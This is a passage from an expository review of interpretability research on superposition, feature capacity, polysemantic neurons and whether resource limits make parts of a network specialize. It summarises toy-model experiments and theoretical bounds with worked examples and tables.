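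Features can also appear to share dimensions because the network hasn't been trained for long enough, even when there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with more features. In one control, the network had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so each feature should have had its own. After 1,500 training steps, 82% of the sparsest features still appeared to be in superposition, but after 8,000 steps none did. When there were too few dimensions, the sharing remained, and with more features per dimension, most features shared at a lower level of sparsity.

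### How the dimensions are divided among many features

With more features, the useful measure is feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself. A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The capacity is 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, 2/3 for each in the 120-degree triangle, and 2/5 for each in a regular pentagon. In all three shapes, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is the largest possible total.

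Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this limit in *Spectral Superposition*. With *F* = *WW*ᵀ, the formula for capacity becomes *C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)² / (*w*ᵢᵀ*Fw*ᵢ). If *F* is invertible, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives *C*ᵢ ≤ *w*ᵢᵀ*F*⁻¹*w*ᵢ. Summing the right-hand side over all features gives the trace of *F*⁻¹*F*, which is *m*. They also trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and many levels of sparsity. In nearly all of them, the capacities added up to almost exactly *m*, the maximum possible.

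Total capacity is fixed, so at the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when it already has one, and gets nothing if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. Gu and colleagues' knapsack explanation of which facts a model stores follows the same rule, with bits in place of dimensions.

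*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* works out the consequences for a variant of the toy model. The network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ*v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², using too few squaring neurons, and *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer depends on their kurtosis *k*, the average of *x*ᵢ⁴, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If an active feature is equally likely to take any value in a range centered on zero, *k* = 1.8/*p*. For *k* above 3 the best allocation is

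*C*ᵢ = [(*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ/λ − 2] / (*k* − 3)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1. The number λ is set so that the capacities add up to *m*. Features with an importance above λ get their own dimension, features below 2λ/(*k* − 1) get none, and those in between share.

For example, suppose four features have importances of 10, 2, 1 and 0.1, the network has two dimensions, and *p* = 0.1. Then *k* is 18, λ is about 2.7, and the capacities are 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The most important feature gets a dimension to itself, the next two share the other dimension, and the last gets no capacity. If *k* were 3 or less, which here means *p* is at least 0.6, the top two features would each get a dimension and the others would get nothing.

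How capacity varies with importance depends on the model. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a feature's capacity stays near 1/2 over a wide range of importance instead of changing smoothly, because pairing features in opposite directions works so well there. With six features in three dimensions, a feature shares a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the rest. The claim that the most important features get their own dimension is therefore less well supported than the claim that unimportant ones get none.

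How often a feature occurs also affects how much room it gets. Elhage and colleagues trained a network that arranged five equally sparse features as a pentagon in two dimensions, then changed the frequency of one of them. When they made it more common, the other four moved away from it, leaving it more room. When they made it rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the rest as two opposite pairs. Guo and colleagues found that among 10,000 features, the more frequent ones also tended to take up more of the space, and the rarest were the last to get a direction.

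A network can represent some features much more strongly than others even when the features are all alike. Guo and colleagues gave 10,000 features the same importance and frequency, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of ordinary length and the rest vectors of almost zero length. Every feature got a direction only when the network was wider than a certain threshold. But the networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, so a network that is very short of width drops some features and also overlaps those it keeps.

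### Which features share with which

Real features are rarely independent. In the two-feature example, the only part of their relationship that matters for sharing is *q*, the probability that both are active. Sharing a dimension in opposite directions adds a loss of *q*/3, which is zero for features that never occur together and high for those that usually do.

Two features that usually occur together can also share a dimension by using the same direction, with length 1/√2. Both outputs then equal the average of the two strengths. This works well when both features are active and badly when only one is, and the loss is *p*/3 − *q*/4. The table compares the three options at *p* = 0.1.

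| Probability *q* that both are active | Chance that one is active when the other is | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 (independent) | 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

Giving two features opposite directions works better than giving them the same direction if *q*/*p* is below 4/7, meaning that when one feature is active, the other is active less than about 57% of the time.

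Elhage and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time (anticorrelated features), the trained networks tended to overlap them, especially in opposite directions. The networks placed correlated features, which were all active or inactive together, at right angles if there was room. With less room, the networks placed these features close together, and with even less, they merged them into a single direction that represented their sum.

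One experiment had two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions. The networks tended to arrange the six features along three perpendicular axes, with a feature from one set at one end of each axis and a feature from the other set at the opposite end. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the features within each set were again nearly perpendicular to each other, although the network as a whole was in superposition.

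Sharing dimensions this way works against modules organized by subject. Suppose a network has two dimensions for four features: acids, salts, the past historic and the French subjunctive. Each feature is active in 10% of passages. Two features from the same subject are both active in 5% of passages, and two from different subjects in 0.1%. If chemistry gets one dimension and French the other, each dimension holds an opposite pair with *q* = 0.05, and the total loss is 0.033. If acids share a dimension with the past historic and salts share one with the subjunctive, the total loss is 0.0007, about one-fiftieth as much. But each subject then uses both dimensions, and removing the dimension for acids also removes the past historic.

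Networks of this kind divide into separate parts, but the parts don't correspond to subjects. Ivanov and colleagues proved that when the capacities add up to exactly *m*, the features fall into groups, and each feature interferes only with others in its group. In the experiment with six features, each group consisted of one feature from each set, all sharing an axis. A researcher who found such groups in a real network could easily mistake them for modules.

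Co-occurrence also makes it less arbitrary which features share dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten networks in each of several conditions, with 30 classes represented in 10 dimensions. The angles between particular classes had a correlation of only 0.17 from one network to another when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.88 when there were correlations throughout the data. Comparing independently trained models is therefore a less reliable way to detect mixtures of unrelated features than it seems, since models trained on the same data may learn the same mixture.

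### When related features overlap

At most 2*m* directions, arranged in opposite pairs, fit into *m* dimensions without any two pointing partly toward each other. If a network represents more features than that, some must overlap positively, which makes one feature look slightly active whenever the other is. This does the least harm, and can even help, when the two features tend to occur together, so there is a reason for related features to share dimensions.

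Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on 12 features correlated in a circle, like the months of the year, so that each occurred most often with its neighbors. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, with neighbors close together. Starting at six dimensions, it switched to six opposite pairs, which need exactly one dimension each. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own.

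They then replaced the artificial features with real words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clear clusters, such as sports terms or proper names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the team added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. In the two-feature example, two opposite vectors of length 1 have a total squared length of 2, while two merged vectors of length 1/√2 have a total of 1, so merging reduces the penalty.

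Overlap between related words was often useful. The network could hardly recover the word "Beatles" when it appeared alone in the input. In 81% of the real passages that contained it, the other words improved recovery, because names and terms associated with the band raised the network's output for "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

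These results limit the argument against modules by subject, which is strongest when features are independent or seldom occur together and the network has room for opposite pairs. Real text has strong correlations and developers routinely use weight decay, so a language model that packs many features into each dimension may well place related ones close together. In these experiments, the networks with the fewest dimensions per feature grouped features by subject most clearly, as we would expect if scarcity causes specialization.

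A cluster of directions is still not a module, because the directions for sports terms can lie close together and also overlap with those for the names of chemicals. The clusters exist only in the shared vector *h*. The toy model has no hidden neurons that could specialize in a cluster, so it cannot show whether features that share a direction would also share a neuron.

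## Why shared directions need not mean shared neurons

The vector that a transformer passes between layers usually has fewer entries than each MLP layer has neurons. Hoffmann and colleagues' 73-million-parameter model, for example, has a width of 640 and 2,560 neurons in each MLP layer. Each of these layers could receive 2,000 features with overlapping directions and still have a separate neuron for each feature. The number of features alone does not determine whether training produces this arrangement.

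### Why single neurons are special directions

Rotating all the feature directions together makes no difference to the toy model without hidden neurons, but it matters once the hidden layer has an activation function. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees in the earlier example of two neurons for French and chemistry, then chemistry at strength 1 gives the neurons inputs of −0.71 and 0.71. The ReLU turns the first into 0. Reading each feature along its own direction then gives 0.5 for both, instead of the correct values of 1 for chemistry and 0 for French that we got before the rotation.

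Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*). They gave it five neurons and ten features, with each feature 25% less important than the one before. Networks this small often trained badly, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, neurons began to represent two features and then more, and some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

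One weakness of the experiment, which its designers point out, is that the network only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU doesn't help. When the designers gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that requires the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. Feature strengths now ranged from −1 to 1. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), a network that doesn't share neurons needs two per feature, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. Each neuron again represented one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

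At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while some other neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few more. If we looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly, we would mistake it for a monosemantic one.

In one network, two features, A and B, share a neuron that computes ReLU(2A − B/2). The neuron adds half its value to A's output and twice its value to B's. If B is −0.6 and A is absent, the neuron's value is 0.3, which adds the correct 0.6 to B's output and an error of only 0.15 to A's. If A is 0.6 and B is absent, the value is 1.2, which adds the correct 0.6 to A's output but an error of 2.4 to B's. A second neuron prevents that error by responding to A and pushing B's output below zero, which the ReLU on the output then changes to zero.

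### Separate neurons for overlapping features

These networks had fewer neurons than features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied a case closer to an MLP layer in a transformer, where the features already overlap in the input but there may be plenty of neurons. They used a fixed random projection to compress 512 features into 64 dimensions, then trained a layer of ReLU neurons to recover the original features. On average, eight features were active at a time. They then tested the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

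With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons but practically the same loss. Those trained at low learning rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features. In the network trained at the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five more had two, even though there were eight features per dimension.

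The monosemantic neurons all had clearly negative biases, which makes sense if the biases filter out interference. Random unit vectors in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so a neuron aimed at one feature picks up noise from eight others with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A negative bias removes most of this noise.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to produce monosemantic networks. They started every bias near −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and let the biases drift slowly toward zero until neurons began to respond. The networks ended up with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature at every learning rate they tried. But the result depends on the task. When the layer had to compute absolute values, a negative starting bias was not enough by itself to make the networks monosemantic, and the more monosemantic networks also had a lower loss.

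Even the most monosemantic networks had about as many polysemantic neurons as input dimensions, with 65 neurons for 64 dimensions and 33 for 32. Together, these neurons computed a roughly linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

Adding neurons lowered the loss until there was one per feature. Beyond that, it mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Each extra neuron also requires more computation, because it adds 576 weights here, 64 to read the input and 512 to write the output. The team tried to avoid this extra computation by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same compute.

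Some networks with fewer neurons than features still had many monosemantic neurons if they started with negative biases. Their loss was indistinguishable from that of more polysemantic networks at 16 to 128 neurons, and slightly higher at 256 to 512.

In Jermyn and colleagues' experiment, sparsity had the opposite effect from the one Elhage and colleagues found. Making features more common made the neurons more polysemantic, and when about 128 features were active at once, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. The likely reason is that the two experiments have different bottlenecks. A network with too few neurons can drop dense features and keep the others separate. In Jermyn and colleagues' setup, the projection has already mixed the features, and when too many are active at once, no neuron can isolate one of them.

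### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, using a version of the toy model with no biases and at least as many hidden units as features. Each input had exactly one active feature. The hidden units had no activation function, but a penalty on the sum of their absolute activations distinguished individual units from other directions, much as an activation function would.

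At the start of training, every feature has small random weights to all the units. If *w*ᵢ is the list of feature *i*'s weights and *w* is the size of one of them, then, leaving out constants and interference, *w* changes at the rate

(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)*w* − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term comes from the benefit of representing the feature and is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²) therefore grow and the others shrink. As |*w*ᵢ| approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one is left. It is usually the one that was largest at the start.

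Two features collide if they end up on the same unit. With *d* features and *n* units, each pair has a 1/*n* chance of colliding. There are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about *d*²/(2*n*).

The outcome of a collision depends on the signs of the two features' weights. If the signs are the same, each feature looks like the other, and training removes the weaker one from the unit to reduce the resulting error. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair like those in the original toy model. This causes no error when only one of them is active, so training does not separate them. About half of collisions have opposite signs, which leaves roughly *d*²/4*n* polysemantic units.

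Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 units, and the number of polysemantic units closely followed this formula. Adding units reduces accidental sharing only slowly. The formula gives 64 polysemantic units when there is one unit per feature, 4 when there are sixteen per feature, and 1 when there are 64 per feature, which would require 16,384 units.

The mechanism probably depends on the features never being active together. If they sometimes were, a shared unit would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. Most unrelated features in text very rarely occur together, so this pressure could be weak in a language model too. A more serious limitation is that the surviving pairs use opposite signs. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so it could not carry both features in this way. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in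 the activations can also produce accidental sharing, so the penalty is not the only possible cause.

### A shortage that leaves neurons monosemantic

Conversely, a network can have too few neurons and still not learn to share them among features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, gave a network 50 neurons and asked it to compute ReLU(*x*) separately for each of 100 features. Each feature was active 2% of the time, so the inputs were very sparse. Trained with the usual squared error, the network computed half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the rest.

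They then changed only the loss, from the square of each error to its fourth power. The network now computed all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. To check that a feature's set of neurons identified it, they moved the activations of one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network then output the second feature. The trained network's fourth-power error was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes 50 features exactly and drops the others.

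The exponent determines how bad one large error is compared with many small ones. Under squared error, missing a feature by 0.8 adds as much loss as 16 errors of 0.2. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 256. Dropping a feature causes a few large errors, while sharing neurons causes many small ones, so a higher exponent favors sharing. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, starting at 2.5, had this effect.

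An earlier experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to show sharing under squared error as well. Their network, also with 50 neurons for 100 features, reached a lower loss than it could have by computing only 50 features perfectly. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a flaw in the setup. A connection that bypassed the neurons mixed small amounts of the other inputs into each target, and the network lowered its loss by fitting that mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared, even in a network already trained with it.

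Elhage and colleagues did find neuron sharing under squared error in the absolute-value task. The ReLU on their network's output may explain this, because it can remove interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network has no output ReLU, so any interference goes straight into the answer. Language models train on a different loss and have many layers in which to correct errors, so we can't tell from either experiment which behavior to expect from them.

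### How many neurons and parameters computation needs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a network could gain by sharing neurons. It considers a layer that receives yes-or-no features and computes the AND of every pair, a new feature that is true when both are. For example, the layer would combine "the text is in French" and "the passage names an acid" into "a French passage that names an acid". The obvious method uses a separate neuron for each pair, or about 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features.

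Their construction connects each neuron to a random selection of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires only when at least two of its features are active. A later layer detects whether French and acids are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. All of these neurons fire if both features are active. If only French is active, each one fires only if it is also connected to some other active feature, which is unusual when few features are active. Each neuron helps compute many pairs, so all of them are polysemantic.

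The number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of log *d* if each input feature has its own entry, and roughly as √*d* if the inputs overlap. These results describe very large *d*, and the constants can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸ *d* in the first bound is about 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, which gives more neurons than the obvious method needs.

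Errors can also build up over many layers. Hänni and colleagues added layers that clean up the features between steps. With these, a network needs a width of about *d*^(2/3) to imitate a deep circuit with *d* features per layer. They also proved that a linear probe can read the AND of any pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights. Finding a combined feature with a probe is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

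Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction by counting. Suppose we must be able to set a layer's parameters so that it passes on *d* features in any order we choose. There are *d*! possible orders, each needing different parameter settings, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(*d*!) bits, which is roughly *d* log₂ *d*. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 per feature. A similar limit applies to a layer that must be able to compute any chosen list of *d* ANDs, and a weaker form still holds if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs below one half.

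Each parameter holds a limited number of bits, so the parameter count has to grow at least as fast as *d* log *d*. A square layer with *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so *n* has to grow at least as fast as √(*d* log *d*). Adler and Shavit constructed networks that come close to this limit.

| Task, with few features active at once | Growth in the number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Store which of *d* features are active | log *d* is enough |
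| Compute all pairwise ANDs of *d* overlapping features | about √*d* is enough |
| Imitate a deep circuit with *d* features per layer | about *d*^(2/3) is enough |
| Compute any chosen list of *d* ANDs | at least √(*d* log *d*); √*d* log *d* is enough |

The second row is consistent with the limit in the last row, even though *d* features have far more than *d* pairs. The limit applies to a network that must be able to learn arbitrary combinations, whereas "all pairs" is one fixed rule that takes very few bits to state. A language model has to learn both regular rules, such as those in grammar, and arbitrary links, such as the one between a company and the acid it makes.

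### Saving neurons without saving parameters

Superposition therefore saves neurons, but it doesn't reduce the information needed to specify which features go together. A layer with one neuron for each of a million ANDs needs only two incoming connections per neuron, or two million in all. In an ordinary dense layer, every neuron also has a weight for each of the other inputs, and nearly all of those weights would be zero. Sharing neurons packs the useful connections into a much smaller matrix with few zeros, but a network that has run out of storage can't get more by making its neurons polysemantic. This agrees with the measurements of storage capacity, in which bits per parameter hardly depended on how many neurons a model had.

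The two shortages usually occur together because of how dense layers are built. A layer whose million weights form a square matrix has only 1,000 neurons. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Adler and Shavit's count would allow those weights to reorder up to about 220,000 features. Real networks are unlikely to reach that ceiling, but it shows that a layer can run out of neurons well before it runs out of weights.

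In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of having too few neurons from those of having too few parameters. Their network had to detect whether all four inputs in any of eight groups were true. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. They then split each neuron in two, divided its connections between the halves, and continued training without changing the number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each group's inputs together and to 88.7% when they divided the connections at random.

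Even a random split helps, because two groups can collide on a neuron only if it has connections to all eight of their inputs. If each half keeps half of the connections, the chance of this falls to 1/256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was. Kong and colleagues also found gains in image classifiers, mostly where many features had to share few neurons, but they did not test transformers.

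Their success contrasts with Jermyn and colleagues' failed attempt to remove connections. In the task with eight groups, each input has its own entry, so a neuron can ignore most entries without losing anything. After a random projection, each feature is spread over all 64 entries, and a neuron that reads only some of them receives a weaker signal. The vector inside a transformer is more like the projected input. But some of the image classifiers also received inputs with features spread over many entries, and they still improved.

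A shortage of parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for polysemantic neurons. They can result from random starting weights, and a network with too few neurons can drop some features and give each remaining one its own neuron. A shortage does favor sharing when the layers are dense, the features are sparse, and many small errors increase the loss less than a few large ones. Language models clearly meet the first condition and probably the second, but the third is uncertain. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited capacity and how much from other causes.

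## When scarcity makes parts of a network specialize

In the experiments described so far, networks with too little capacity dropped features or mixed them. The idea that scarcity makes parts of a network specialize comes mostly from neuroscience. Different regions of the brain do different jobs, and every neuron and connection uses energy and takes up space. Several groups have used small artificial networks to test whether similar constraints produce specialization.

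Researchers in this field often call any densely connected group of neurons a module, whatever it does. "Block" is a clearer term, because the question is whether such a group does one job.

### Two blocks and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two blocks of neurons. Each network received two images of handwritten digits and had to name a particular one of them if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other if not. Béna and Goodman also trained each network on the reversed rule so that the task would not favor either digit.

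An efficient network could have each block recognize one digit. The blocks would then need to exchange only one bit each, to indicate whether their digit is odd or even.

The blocks were recurrent, meaning that their neurons fed back into one another over several time steps, so the blocks had time to exchange information. All *n* neurons in a block connected to one another, but between the blocks, only a fraction *p* of the *n*² possible links existed in each direction. In the first experiment, each block had 25 neurons and received only one of the digits. Each block also had its own output, and the more confident output became the network's answer.

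A standard measure of how separate the blocks are is *Q*, the share of links that lie inside blocks minus the share expected if the links were random. Each block has *n*² internal links, and *pn*² links lead from it to the other block, so the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*). With two equal blocks, random links would put half of them inside. Therefore

*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1 − *p*)/2(1 + *p*)

which can't exceed 0.5.

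| Fraction *p* of possible links | Links in each direction, with 25 neurons per block | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. They trained a separate network to read each digit from the state of a single block. They trained another to read the digits from both blocks together, then silenced one block and measured how much accuracy fell. Finally, they checked how similar a block's state remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

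Each measure gives a block one score per digit, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose that, under the first measure, one digit can be read from a block with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 19%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the other block's scores also differ by 0.8, the network's specialization is 0.8 when that block's higher score is for the other digit, and 0 when it is for the same digit.

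By all three measures, specialization was weak even when *Q* was above 0.4, a level that researchers usually consider very modular. It rose sharply only when *Q* was close to its maximum. This may be because the blocks still have many links between them at lower values of *Q*. The table shows that at *p* = 0.1, each block has about 62 links to the other but needs to send only one bit, which leaves plenty of room to send the identity of its digit as well.

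Networks with fewer links were also less accurate, so the most specialized networks performed worst. Each block received only one digit and could get information about the other digit only through the links. High specialization in this experiment may therefore mean only that little information passed between the blocks, not that they divided work either could have done.

### When one block cannot do both jobs

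Giving both digits to both blocks is a better test, because each block must then make less use of an input it receives in order to specialize. Béna and Goodman still found some specialization in these networks, though less than with separate inputs. It depended mainly on the number of neurons in each block, whereas with separate inputs it depended mainly on the number of links. The blocks specialized when each was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

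This could explain the duplication that makes dividing the work worthwhile. A large block has room to recognize both digits, and if both blocks do so, the network does the same work twice. Smaller blocks have no room for this duplication, so the network can do the whole task only if the blocks divide it between them.

Specialization also required the two digits to be different enough. When Béna and Goodman made the digits more likely to be equal, specialization disappeared, because a block with information about one digit already had a lot of information about the other. Specialization was stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each letter from a different part of the alphabet. A network can reuse much of what it learns about recognizing digits for both images, but learning to recognize an A does not help much with recognizing a T.

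Specialization also depended on how the network produced its answer. It was stronger when both blocks fed a common output, and stronger still when their signals first passed through a layer of only five neurons. When the more confident block determined the answer, one block often determined every answer, which required it to have information about both digits. The two blocks still had different roles then, but the measures did not count this as specialization.

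The degree of specialization even changed while a network processed a single pair of images. It dropped as soon as the blocks began to exchange signals over many links. If the images contained noise that changed at every step, specialization kept falling, presumably because each step gave the blocks new information to exchange.

Most of these results rely on the first measure, which detects any information that a separate network can extract from a block, even if the rest of the network never uses it. It is therefore a weaker test of modules than removal, although all three measures gave similar results in the first experiment.

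Other work confirms that dividing a network into blocks doesn't guarantee that the blocks will do different jobs. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis of simple linear networks. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters made the network less accurate and did not make the clusters specialize.

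Making links scarcer can even prevent a division of labour. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* describes networks in which strict limits on communication between blocks led one block to do the whole task. This fits the threshold Béna and Goodman found. If one block has enough neurons and receives all the necessary input, a network with few links can perform the task without the other block.

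### Charging for connections

Béna and Goodman divided their network into blocks themselves. In a second kind of experiment, researchers start with an undivided network, penalize connections, and check whether blocks form.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson did this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), using simulated evolution instead of training. Their networks received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained an object, one of certain patterns. In each generation, the better networks had more offspring, with random changes to the offspring's connections. One group of populations evolved for accuracy alone. In the other, selection also favored a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The simulation positioned the neurons to minimize this sum.

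| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs belonged to different blocks | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solved the left half perfectly and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The last two rows matter because a high *Q* describes only the wiring. Networks with a connection cost often also divided the problem, and they were more accurate. Clune and colleagues suggest that fewer connections gave evolution fewer parameters to optimize. These networks also adapted faster when the question changed to whether either half contained an object, taking a median of 3 generations instead of 65.

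Selection for accuracy alone doesn't favor modular networks, because a tangled network can answer just as well. Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at every combination of connection cost and *Q*, and found perfect ones at all levels of *Q*. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were all modular.

Clune and colleagues got similar results when they counted connections and ignored their length. This matters for language models, because their neurons have no positions and so their connections have no length. In another test, networks had to solve five independent logic problems. With a penalty on connections, a separate block formed for each problem in nearly every run. Without the penalty this almost never happened, so separable tasks alone were not enough to produce separate blocks.

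Before this work, the leading explanation for modular networks was that they evolve when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that changing goals produce modules only at certain rates of change, and fail to do so in some types of network. A connection cost produces modules even when the goal stays the same. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that it can also produce modules within modules.

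Language models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss, so results from evolution may not carry over. Spatially embedded networks are a closer comparison. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity*, trained recurrent networks of 100 neurons, each with a fixed position in a box of 5 by 5 by 4. They minimized

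*L* = *L*_task + γ Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ| *D*ᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight between two neurons, *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and *C*ᵢⱼ measures how easily signals pass between them by all possible routes. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. For comparison, they trained networks with a plain penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, known as an L1 penalty.

*Q* rose during training under both penalties, and rose further in the spatially embedded networks. This happened in both a memory task and a spoken-digit task with neurons that fire in pulses, as biological ones do. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) likewise summarizes earlier experiments of this kind as producing sparse, modular networks that still did their tasks well. But *Q* measures wiring, and the digit experiments found values above 0.4 with hardly any specialization, so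 these results are better evidence for blocks than for modules.

This wiring seems to help because it uses few connections. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), networks with disconnected blocks imposed by design and no penalty on connections performed no better than randomly connected networks.

### Penalties that make a network sparse

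In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) removed two more special features of these experiments, the distances and the recurrent connections. They trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to do five calculations on the same pair of binary numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). The only added constraint was an L1 penalty on the weights.

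To find out what each weight did, the researchers set it to zero and measured the change in each of the five answers. They then calculated a score that is high when each important weight mainly affects one answer. The median score for the weights into the third hidden layer was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong penalty. Weights into the first layer specialized much less, so the early part of the network remained largely shared across the tasks.

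They also kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation and removed the rest. The reduced network still did that calculation well and the others worse, and the same was true of a very small transformer. This is weaker evidence of specialization than the scores for the hidden layers, because each calculation had its own output neurons. The weights leading to the other outputs cannot affect the calculation being kept, so the procedure tends to remove them, and performance on the other calculations drops even if they all share the same hidden layers completely.

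The type of penalty made a large difference. When Shi, Ouyang and Qian penalized the squares of the weights, more weights were important, and those weights were less specialized. Suppose a neuron can get the same signal from two inputs, using either one weight of 1 or two weights of 0.5. The absolute values add up to 1 either way, but the squares add up to 1 with one weight and 0.5 with two. A penalty on squares therefore favors spreading a task over many connections, whereas a penalty per connection favors using as few as possible.

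### What a dense transformer lacks

The experiments with two blocks depend on four conditions: the designer defines the blocks in advance, links between them are scarce, the task has separable parts, and one block has too few neurons to do the whole task. The other experiments don't need predefined blocks, but they replace the scarce links with a penalty on connections. A dense transformer meets few of these conditions.

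A language model's MLP layers have no internal boundaries. The closest thing to a barrier is the order of the layers, since an early layer cannot use what a later one computes. A model might therefore have to store the same fact twice. If it identifies a company only in layer 20, a fact stored in layer 5 about what that company makes comes too early to be useful. A shortage of parameters would leave less room for such duplicates, but removing them would not create separate modules for subjects such as chemistry and French.

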